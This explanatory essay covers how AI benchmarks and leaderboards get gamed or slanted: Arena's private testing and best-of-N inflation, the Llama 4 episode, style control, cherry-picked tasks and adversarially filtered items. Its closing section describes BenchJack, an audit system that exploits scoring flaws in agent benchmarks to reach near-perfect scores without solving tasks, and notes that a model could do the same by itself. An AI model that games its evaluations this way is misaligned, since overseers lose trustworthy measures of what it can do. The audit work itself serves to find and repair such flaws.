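Nobody has run such an experiment on a working leaderboard. The closest real case is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which ranks models by visitors' votes. Developers could learn what voters like by entering unreleased models, by collecting visitors' prompts and, from August 2024, by reading the operators' analysis of how an answer's style affects votes. Only the analysis was public, so the case allows a rough comparison between private and published knowledge.

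### How votes become ratings

Arena calculates its strength scores by logistic regression, according to *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard. Each vote becomes one row of data, with 1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and 0 everywhere else. Arena publishes the strengths on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51.4%.

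Every score has some error because the number of votes is limited. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents and never ties, a rough formula is

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. The method also assumes that the votes behind a score are a fair sample of how the model performs. This assumption fails if a developer collects several scores and publishes only the best.

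### The best of ten equal models

Companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model on Arena under code names, see the scores in private and put only their favourite on the public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers were doing this. The researchers examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They identified the makers mostly by asking the models who had built them, so some attributions may be wrong. But testing unreleased models was certainly common, since Arena itself counted more than 300 such evaluations by April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard,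 and they disclosed this.

Publishing only the best of several versions' scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies whose measured scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution. The chance that all ten fall below a given level is the chance for one copy raised to the tenth power. This equals one half when each copy has a 93.3% chance of falling below the level, which is then 1.50 standard deviations above the true score. The best of the ten scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.50 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 too high. Combining this with the rough formula for the standard error gives the following gains from luck alone.

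| Identical copies tested | Average advantage of the best, in standard deviations | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Both deviations are far larger than the error left after 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the versions.

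LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers chose. Their own simulation, based on Arena votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. They added that even this gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from choosing a version that is truly better, and argues that helping developers choose well is part of a benchmark's job.

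The operators are probably right about luck. Their second argument depends on why voters preferred the chosen version. The higher score is deserved if they preferred it for more accurate answers, but if they preferred it for longer and more cheerful ones, the developer has gamed the leaderboard, and fresh votes will not correct the score because new visitors have the same tastes. A developer who tests 27 versions can learn what voters reward without a published profile, much as the research agent in the earlier example found the weak point of its score by trial and error.

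Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a gap this size is expected by chance. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These margins also overlap slightly. A model with a 38-point lead would beat the other only about 55% of the time, but in a crowded part of the table that lead can move it up nine places.

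### Training on the prompts

Testing on Arena also gives a developer the prompts that visitors send to its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Companies received more data if they entered more versions or if Arena showed their models more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's figure is 38.6% if its separate 8.9% for fully open-source models is included, so the two sides disagree more over which models count as open than over the amounts.

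Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much training on such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-weight Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

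| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the set of academic questions, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure any gain in human votes. MMLU is also an odd check on whether the improvement was real, because a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning anatomy or law. Conversations from another source would have been a better control.

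*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes how a developer could use the prompts without training on them. It could check, for example, how many involve mathematics or are in Russian, and adjust the proportions of its other training data to match. This comes closer to the worry about ability profiles, because a profile would offer similar but rougher guidance. Singh and colleagues did not test this method, so the table does not show how much of the gain it would produce.

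### What the operators changed

The two sides also disagreed about how secret the private testing had been. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had not made this clear.

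In September 2025, LMArena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, keep this system but still let developers test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a model before its test ends. A developer who puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

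*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly recommended publishing the score of every version tested and limiting how many a developer may test at once, for example to three. The operators did not adopt these recommendations. The new rules deal with luck and with substituted models, but they do much less to stop developers from learning what voters like. Arena still shares conversations from the private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

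### Publishing how style sways votes

On 28 August 2024, LMSYS published an analysis of how much the length and formatting of answers influenced Arena's voters, along with a correction for this influence called style control. The analysis resembles an ability profile because it estimated how strongly scores depend on something other than the quality the leaderboard is meant to measure.

The method adds a few terms to the formula behind the ratings:

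log-odds that A beats B = a − b + g × (length difference) + similar terms for formatting

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before, and g is the weight that voters give to length. LMSYS counted length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce, and measured the difference as a proportion of the total:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

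The length difference is therefore only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled all the differences so that the weights could be compared. Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the new scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer beats an equally good one about 56% of the time.

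After the correction, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top model stayed first. LMSYS warned that style control could overcorrect. A model that works through a problem step by step gives longer answers that are also more often right, and style control would attribute part of that advantage to length.

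The makers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI model judges the answers, had already introduced a correction for length. They measure the difference in another way:

length difference = tanh((length of A − length of B) / typical difference)

The function tanh leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1. If the typical difference in length is 200 tokens, an extra 20 tokens counts as 0.1 whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500. AlpacaEval's correction is therefore less sensitive than Arena's to padding in very short answers. Both operators told developers that length had been raising scores and offered a ranking in which it no longer did.

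### Did developers respond?

Developers were already making models that benefited from voters' taste for length before August 2024. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the correction lowered GPT-4o-mini and raised Claude. The general tendency was already known, since LMSYS cited earlier studies suggesting that people favour attractive, detailed answers. The post mainly added a measurement of the size of the effect on Arena.

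In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues wrote in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on Arena appeared "more emotionally expressive" than earlier ones. They added emojis and tone to the regression, using an AI model to sort each answer's tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. Voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

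| Feature | Weight in August 2024 | Weight in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | Not measured | 0.029 |

The weight for length measures how strongly voters prefer longer answers, so the fact that it stayed nearly constant does not prove that developers ignored the first analysis. Even if every developer had doubled the length of its model's answers, voters might still have had the same preference for the longer of two answers. Detecting a response would require data on whether answers became longer or more heavily formatted after August 2024, which neither analysis tracks.

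Chen and colleagues did notice a change in tone, which the 2024 analysis had not measured. Publishing the weights for length and formatting could have caused this only indirectly, for example if developers looked for another way to please voters once the corrected ranking stopped rewarding length. Developers might equally have learned from private tests that voters like warmth, or made their models friendlier because customers preferred it. Published evidence does not clearly favor any of these explanations, so the case shows no visible effect of publication in either direction.

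The correction would also have hidden some of the effect, because padding an answer cannot help a model in a ranking that fully adjusts for length. The operators seem to have made style control the default on most of their leaderboards by August 2025, since they announced an exception then for the one that compares search tools. It was still the default for text in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But in the first months after the analysis, much of the attention went to the uncorrected ranking, where longer answers still had an advantage. If developers exploited the published weights, models from that period should drop further under style control than models released before it. Anyone could check this with the votes that Arena has made public. Liu (2026), writing on a personal blog, used 140,000 of them to study why models win. To keep the influence of style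 secret, the operators would have had to withhold the votes as well as their own analysis.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version called Maverick quickly reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could download did not seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, Meta had entered a slightly different version that it described as "optimized for conversationality".

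In a statement on 8 April, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised and tuned to human preference. They also said Meta's reading of the rules did not match what they expected. They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public inspection and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The later rule that a tested model must be identical to the released one addresses the same problem.

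Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Financial Times published in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved its scores by not running the same model on every benchmark (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the same interview, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the remark as an admission of manipulation. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

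This is the clearest public case of a developer exploiting what a leaderboard rewards. Meta knew that Arena's voters liked a conversational style and entered a model tuned for it. But it had tested 27 private versions in the preceding months, which gave it better information than the style analysis, and nothing on record shows that it used the published weights. The practice LeCun describes requires even less knowledge. A company willing to use a different version for each benchmark can run them all on every test and keep the highest scores, without understanding why any version won.

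Published analysis was more clearly useful in exposing the tactic. Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone and style and showed that part of the experimental version's high rank came from how it wrote, which readers could not have known from the main ranking alone.

Developers can also make their models look better in comparisons by choosing how to run a test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published when they released new models in September 2026. Many of the scores came from competitors' announcements or public leaderboards, often with different tools, time limits or settings. Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 model on a test called AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Reusing a published score is not dishonest, as Marie notes, but a company may tune the set-up carefully for its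 own new model and use older or less favourable results for its rivals. A 23-point gap from differences in set-up could easily be larger than any gain a developer got from an ability profile.

### A search for gaming across benchmarks

Individual scandals cannot show how common gaming is. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in a large collection of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They reasoned that if companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those than on benchmarks that companies never mention.

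To compare models that had taken different tests, they used the two-parameter formula from item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single item. This gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading AI companies had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. Because the capability scale has no natural zero, they had to put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups, and they repeated the calculation with different anchors.

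Models looked more capable on the reported benchmarks, but only by 0.12 units on average, or about a fifth of a year's progress. To test whether chance could explain this gap, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each anchor. The share of random divisions with a gap at least as large, called the p-value, averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

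This counts against gaming having inflated reported scores enormously, but a smaller effect could still matter. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A gap of 0.12 would also be large enough to change the order of the top models, since the ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other. GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier o3 by just 0.14.

The choice of data probably made gaming harder to find. Ho and colleagues left out systems that developers had heavily tuned for one benchmark, because those would have distorted the capability estimates. Limiting the test to recent benchmarks also removed GSM8K and MMLU, which have been public for years and are constantly reported by developers. The nine that remained include FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private. That privacy is an imperfect safeguard, since OpenAI paid for the creation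 of FrontierMath and, according to Branford and Kraft, had only a verbal agreement not to train on it. The data included no Arena scores, so the test has no bearing on Llama 4's rank there.

The formula can miss gaming that every developer does. Suppose every developer tuned its models to the same reported benchmark, and all their scores rose as if each model were 0.3 units more capable. The software estimates the benchmark's difficulty from those scores, so it would lower that estimate by 0.3 units and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. If the inflated benchmark were the anchor, the estimates in both groups would rise, and the comparison would still not reveal the gaming. Averaging over all the models also dilutes the effect of one company gaming more than the rest.

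The division into reported and unreported benchmarks is also rough. A company may report a score on a benchmark it never tuned for, or tune for one and not report a disappointing score. Google DeepMind funded the research and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, so the company has an interest in the answer, but the code is public and others can rerun the study's test.

Ho and colleagues found clearer differences on individual benchmarks. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming and Google on images. A focus on programming would benefit customers who need a programming assistant if it also helps with software outside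 the benchmark, but benchmark scores alone cannot show whether it does.

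## Can someone design a test so that a chosen model wins or loses?

In adversarial test design, a test-maker changes the test so that a chosen model wins or loses, whereas a developer who games a leaderboard changes its model to suit the test. The test-maker can choose or weight existing tasks to put a favoured model ahead, or write new items that a rival will get wrong. People can also look for subjects that a model already in use handles badly, then build a test or an attack around them. An ability profile could help with any of this, but so could a plain table of scores, which most test-makers already have.

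### Choosing among existing tasks

Many benchmarks average the scores from several tasks, so leaving some out can change the winner. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured this on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, by ranking 55 models on every combination of tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks put six different models in first place and produced almost 60 different orderings of the top five.

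Leaving out one task can change which model wins. On the Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle very long inputs, dropping a task about nested lists moved a model from outside the top three to first place. The choice of tasks can also give some data extra weight without anyone announcing it. VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks, includes two that use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting objects and one for judging distance, so a plain average counts those pictures twice.

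In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) examined how many models a biased researcher could present as the best. They ranked 13 models for predicting future values, such as next month's sales, on many combinations of standard datasets, and looked for the combination on which each model ranked highest.

| Datasets chosen | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
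|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Even with six datasets, 77% of the methods could reach the top three if someone chose the datasets to favor them. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but choosing six that favored it would have made it the overall winner.

Choosing which datasets to report can make even a bad method look better than the standard one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a large collection of time-series data, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It did badly over the whole archive, but it beat the standard method on all twenty datasets the researchers chose to report. The paper points out that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers picked their datasets before or after seeing the results.

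These are upper limits, because whoever picked the datasets knew every score and was trying to mislead. An equally small selection can work when it is made honestly. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, used 112 datasets to rank 35 methods that sort time series into categories. Their best procedure chose five datasets that differed as much as possible, and the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.95 with the full one. With 35 methods, that still means a typical shift of about three places, so the top of the ranking could change. When they required the lower end of the correlation's margin of error to be at least 0.90, the median procedure needed 11 datasets. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, none of their procedures met that requirement even with 20 of the 30 datasets.

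A small number of datasets can be misleading or fairly representative, depending on how they are chosen. Gusev and Zaytsev's procedures chose datasets using only their descriptions, without the scores of the methods being ranked. In a further test on 57 language tasks, they wrote a short summary of each task's subject, format and purpose. Choosing tasks by these summaries preserved the ranking better than choosing at random. Information about what tests contain can help an honest test-maker build a short, balanced benchmark.

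### What a profile adds to a table of scores

According to *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at simple logical deduction, so a test-maker could make either model win by choosing between these tasks.

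The two invented models from the contract-law example differ more. Here they take four tests on different kinds of contract.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leases | 84 | 71 |
| Employment contracts | 78 | 72 |
| Insurance policies | 72 | 73 |
| Loan agreements | 66 | 74 |
| Mean | 75 | 72.5 |

A test-maker who favours model B can publish a benchmark of insurance policies and loan agreements, which B wins 73.5 to 69. The test-maker needs only the table of scores to do this.

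Now suppose that somebody publishes a profile showing that recall of details accounts for 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the scores on the four tests, in the order of the table, and deduction for the rest. A scores 90 on pure recall and 60 on pure deduction, while B scores 70 and 75. The gap between them on any such test is

A's lead = 35 × (share of recall) − 15

so A wins when recall accounts for more than about 43% of the score, and B wins when it accounts for less. The profile explains why the models swap places, and it also predicts results on tests that neither has taken. On a new test in which recall accounts for only 10%, B should win by 11.5 points. A test-maker could choose that test in advance and truthfully say that it had not seen any scores.

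A critic can use the same formula to challenge the choice of tests. Recall makes up an average of 30% of the published pair, compared with 50% of all four tests, and B would no longer win if the pair's share were above 43%. The critic can ask why a test of contract law puts so little weight on recalling what a contract says. Real profiles are much less exact than this one, so both the test-maker and the critic would make mistakes.

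In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that comes close to this kind of prediction. Lee and colleagues compared models descended from Meta's Llama with models descended from Alibaba's Qwen, and found two features of a question that predicted which family would do better on it. They then sorted a separate set of questions by those features. On two reasoning benchmarks where the families had been almost level, they could give either family a lead of six to eleven points by choosing which questions to keep. Knowing such features can therefore be enough to make a test favor one family, even without the scores on those questions. An ordinary profile might work less well, because the features need not be abilities of the kind that a profile names.

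Choosing which items to include affects rankings mainly when models' scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, kept the half of each benchmark's items that least favoured any family of models. To avoid circular reasoning, they selected items using one group of developers' models and ranked another group's. The higher-ranked model changed in only 2.5–4.2% of comparisons between models from different families. But among pairs within one percentage point of each other, it changed in 31–47% of comparisons on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11–25% for random halves of similar content and difficulty. On the fifth, WinoGrande, their selection changed no more pairs than random selection did. Zheng and Yang were trying to remove bias, and no family gained consistently, so somebody trying to create bias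 could presumably shift the rankings more.

Strongly one-sided questions are rare, but someone who wanted a chosen model to win or lose could find enough of them to fill a short benchmark. *RankLLM* (2026) examined 35,550 questions answered by 30 models and found 246 (0.7%) on which a single model family accounted for more than 90% of the measured difficulty. For 232 of them, that family was Qwen.

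Choosing tasks based on past scores may not work for long. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked for small sets of tasks that would reproduce the full ranking of AI agents. One method, which chose tasks using the agents' earlier results, reached a rank correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark. In the worst cases, the correlation was only 0.48 on a scientific programming benchmark and 0.56 on one about using websites, because the chosen tasks suited the earlier agents too closely. A test-maker who picks tasks to favour one company's models would have the same problem when new versions appear. If a profile captured abilities that stay relevant from one generation to the next, it could help a rigged test last longer.

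### Writing items against a particular model

Benchmark makers often use a model to find difficult questions. They want to make the test harder for every model, but this method can put the one they use at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 language models and four benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took one model's internal representation of each item, trained simple programs to predict the answers from it, and removed the items that these programs usually got right. The remaining items were hard to answer from that model's representation.

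This lowered every model's score. One of the benchmarks, MNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing gives about 33%. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all the models that Phang and colleagues used as filters lost several places in the ranking on the items they had filtered, and none gained any. The filtered scores were so close together that a few lucky answers could change the order, but luck cannot easily explain this pattern, because chance should also have moved some of the models in the middle of the ranking up.

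The same thing seems to happen when people write the questions. Crowdworkers wrote items for the ANLI benchmark and immediately saw whether they had fooled a model. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the later rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored clearly below chance. This evidence is weaker because they had only a few such datasets to examine. The filtering also kept more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, so a model may lose points on questions whose official answer is doubtful. A critic could expose this by checking the answers.

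Newer benchmarks tend to drop questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. Li shows that if the same answers are used for voting and scoring, a panel member's vote can hurt its own score but never help it. If a panel of four keeps a question when fewer than two members get it right, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three succeeds. In that case, a correct answer removes the question, so the member gets no credit for it, and a wrong answer keeps the question, which counts against the member.

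To find out how large the penalty is, Li simulated random panels from existing results.

| Benchmark | Panel of 8 | Largest panel tested |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 4.1 points | 0.4 points, with 96 models |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 6.5 points | 1.0 point, with 64 models |

The penalty was smaller but did not vanish when Li scored the models on answers that had not been used as votes. With panels of eight on BigCodeBench, members lost 1.2 points on a second version of the tasks with shorter instructions. When half of the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line also lost about 0.7 points compared with a more varied panel.

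Something similar appears to have happened by accident with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its makers used eight models to filter the questions, four of them from Meta's Llama 2 line. Li found results for five of the eight and compared them with similar models that weren't used in the filtering. On the MMLU questions that survived, the five scored an average of 1.7 points lower than expected. Llama-2-13b scored 5.4 points lower than expected, though Yi-6B scored about one point higher. When Li added models descended from the filter models, 36 pairs clearly swapped places in the ranking, and the model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2. Human reviewers also removed some questions after the filtering, which may explain part of the effect. Among the 35 models that scored well above guessing, the order changed no more than it did with random sets of questions.

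These results suggest a simple way to rig a benchmark. A test-maker could put a rival and several of its relatives on a small panel, leave the favoured model off, and call this routine filtering for difficulty. An ability profile would not help the test-maker do this, and it probably would not reveal the rigging either, because the remaining questions might require the same abilities as before. To detect it, a critic would need to know which models were on the panel.

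Having a model write questions is less obviously a problem. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules for software version numbers, and three of its four sources of questions were language models. It found that models had no significant advantage on questions proposed by their own company's model, and one did about 14 points worse on them. But there were only 60 questions from each of these models, so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

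### Searching for a model's weak points

A test-maker with access to a model can search for topics on which it fails. AutoBencher, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues presented in 2024, automates the search. A user sets a goal for the benchmark, such as being difficult for a certain model. Another language model then proposes topics and writes questions, using reference material to help it get the answers right. The software tests the target model and uses the results to propose more promising topics. One search found that Google's Gemini Pro did surprisingly badly on questions about the Permian extinction and about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A quiz on those subjects would make Gemini Pro look ignorant, even if every question were fair.

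EvalTree, by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues (2025), sorts an existing benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities, from broad to narrow, and reports the branches where a model does badly. A rival could use that report to pick questions that make the model look bad. Developers can also use it to improve the model. When Zeng and colleagues generated new training examples for the weak branches, the model improved more than it did with examples chosen without that guidance.

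Publishing a weakness does less damage if the developer reads the report and fixes the problem, but customers who keep using an old version remain exposed. A fraudster who sends a letting agency leases with contradictory dates can succeed with just one unfixed weakness.

A benchmark's ability profile is less useful for this kind of attack than searching the model itself for weaknesses. If contract-law scores hardly depend on reasoning about dates, the fraudster learns that the benchmark barely tests that skill, but the model may still be good at it. He would have to try some leases on the model to find out, and he could have done that without the profile. The profile can save him time by suggesting where to look, but it does the same for the developer and for security researchers, who can test far more cases than he can.

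### Who gains from a slanted test?

Whether anyone would go to this trouble depends on the reward. *The Benchmark Ceiling* sets out the incentive in a simple economic model. A company can spend effort on influencing a benchmark, and this changes the weight of each item:

new weight = original weight + λ × effort × a

Here *a* indicates whether the item favours the company, and λ measures how open the test-maker is to influence. The company's profit is the reward for its score, minus the costs of developing and tuning its AI model and of influencing the test-maker. So companies will try harder to influence a benchmark when more money depends on the result or when the test-maker is easier to persuade.

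Ranking makes this temptation stronger, as the contract-law models show. Suppose B's developer persuades the test-maker to move ten percentage points of weight from recall to deduction. B's score rises by just 0.5 points, but A's falls by 3, so B gains 3.5 points relative to A. The developer would gain very little if customers looked only at B's score, but could gain a great deal if they bought whichever model came first.

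*The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that a test-maker can more easily slant a benchmark by choosing which abilities to include, which kinds of failure to ignore and when to retire inconvenient items, so openly changing the weights is probably not the usual method. The paper calls slanted evaluation normal wherever companies control or fund the tests of their own products, but its data cover what experts earn for writing and judging difficult tasks, not how often slanting happens. The formula therefore gives a good reason for suspicion but does not show that any particular benchmark is slanted.

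*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes a more specific conflict of interest. Some companies that run private tests of AI models also sell training data to the developers they rank. Such a company has the financial motive for bias that Truong and colleagues warn about, but it may also favour its customers without meaning to. If the same experts write training examples and later judge models' answers, a model trained on those examples is likely to share their tastes and get better marks. The profile of abilities might still look balanced, because the advantage comes from the judges.

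### Would a public profile help riggers or critics more?

Most of the methods described here work without a profile. Roque and colleagues made weak forecasting methods look good using only a table of results, and a test-maker can put a rival on the filtering panel without knowing which abilities the questions require. The people who run a benchmark are best placed to rig it, and a public profile helps them least because they can test the competing models in private and calculate a profile without publishing it.

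Critics usually start with much less information. If a company publishes only the average of two contract tests, outsiders cannot see that it left out two others. A profile would show them that the published tests depend mostly on deduction. With scores for each ability, they could work out how far the weights would have to change before another model won. In a position paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that to diagnose and validate benchmarks properly, researchers need item-level data, meaning each model's answer to each question. The evidence on filtering supports them, since Li could not have found the Llama 2 effect in total scores. On this evidence, public profiles probably help critics more than riggers, although nobody has tested this by asking people to rig a benchmark with and without a profile.

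A published profile could help a dishonest test-maker in two situations. If the items are private, outsiders cannot check the profile, so the test-maker could publish a flattering one. The test-maker could also match a respected benchmark's profile and bias the test through something the profile does not measure. In the LSIRM analysis, two versions of a Mistral model swapped order between questions whose correct answer was A and those whose correct answer was C. Choosing questions by answer letter would therefore favour one version, and a list of abilities would not show this.

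Even a critic with an accurate profile and all the items may be unable to prove that the test-maker was dishonest. The profile shows how much the choice of weights matters, but not whether the test-maker chose them sincerely. To tell, the critic would need to know whether the test-maker chose the weights before or after seeing the scores.

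## What happens when a benchmark's flaws are published?

Benchmark audits, like ability profiles, are a kind of published diagnosis, but they are better documented. In an audit, researchers look for flaws in a benchmark's scoring and publish what they find, often with software that lets anyone repeat the search. The findings can help maintainers fix the benchmark, but they can also show developers how to gain points their models haven't earned.

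### Full marks without solving a task

Many recent audits concern agent benchmarks, in which an AI model works through many steps on a computer, such as editing files or clicking through websites, and software checks the result. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, an AI system that looks for ways to score highly on such benchmarks without doing the tasks. They first reviewed known cases of cheating and sorted the causes into eight kinds of flaw. In some benchmarks, the model works in the same environment as the checking program and can interfere with it. Others leave the answers where the model can find them, accept results the model could have altered, or match answers so loosely that wrong ones earn credit.

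BenchJack reads a benchmark's code to learn how the scoring works, searches for the eight kinds of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it through the official scoring program. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test, so a model could carry out the same exploit by itself.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total. It reported 219 flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on all of them. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the danger, because most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the score meaningless.

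Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported early results on 22 April, before the paper appeared in May 2026. The team's exploits had scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, but only 73% on OSWorld, a test of using desktop programs. In the May paper, OSWorld was among the nine benchmarks with near-perfect scores. The first exploit that researchers publish may therefore understate how badly a benchmark can fail.

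### How well the repairs worked

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a second AI system patch each benchmark against the exploit, and ran BenchJack again on the patched version. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack could look for new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, remained highly vulnerable.

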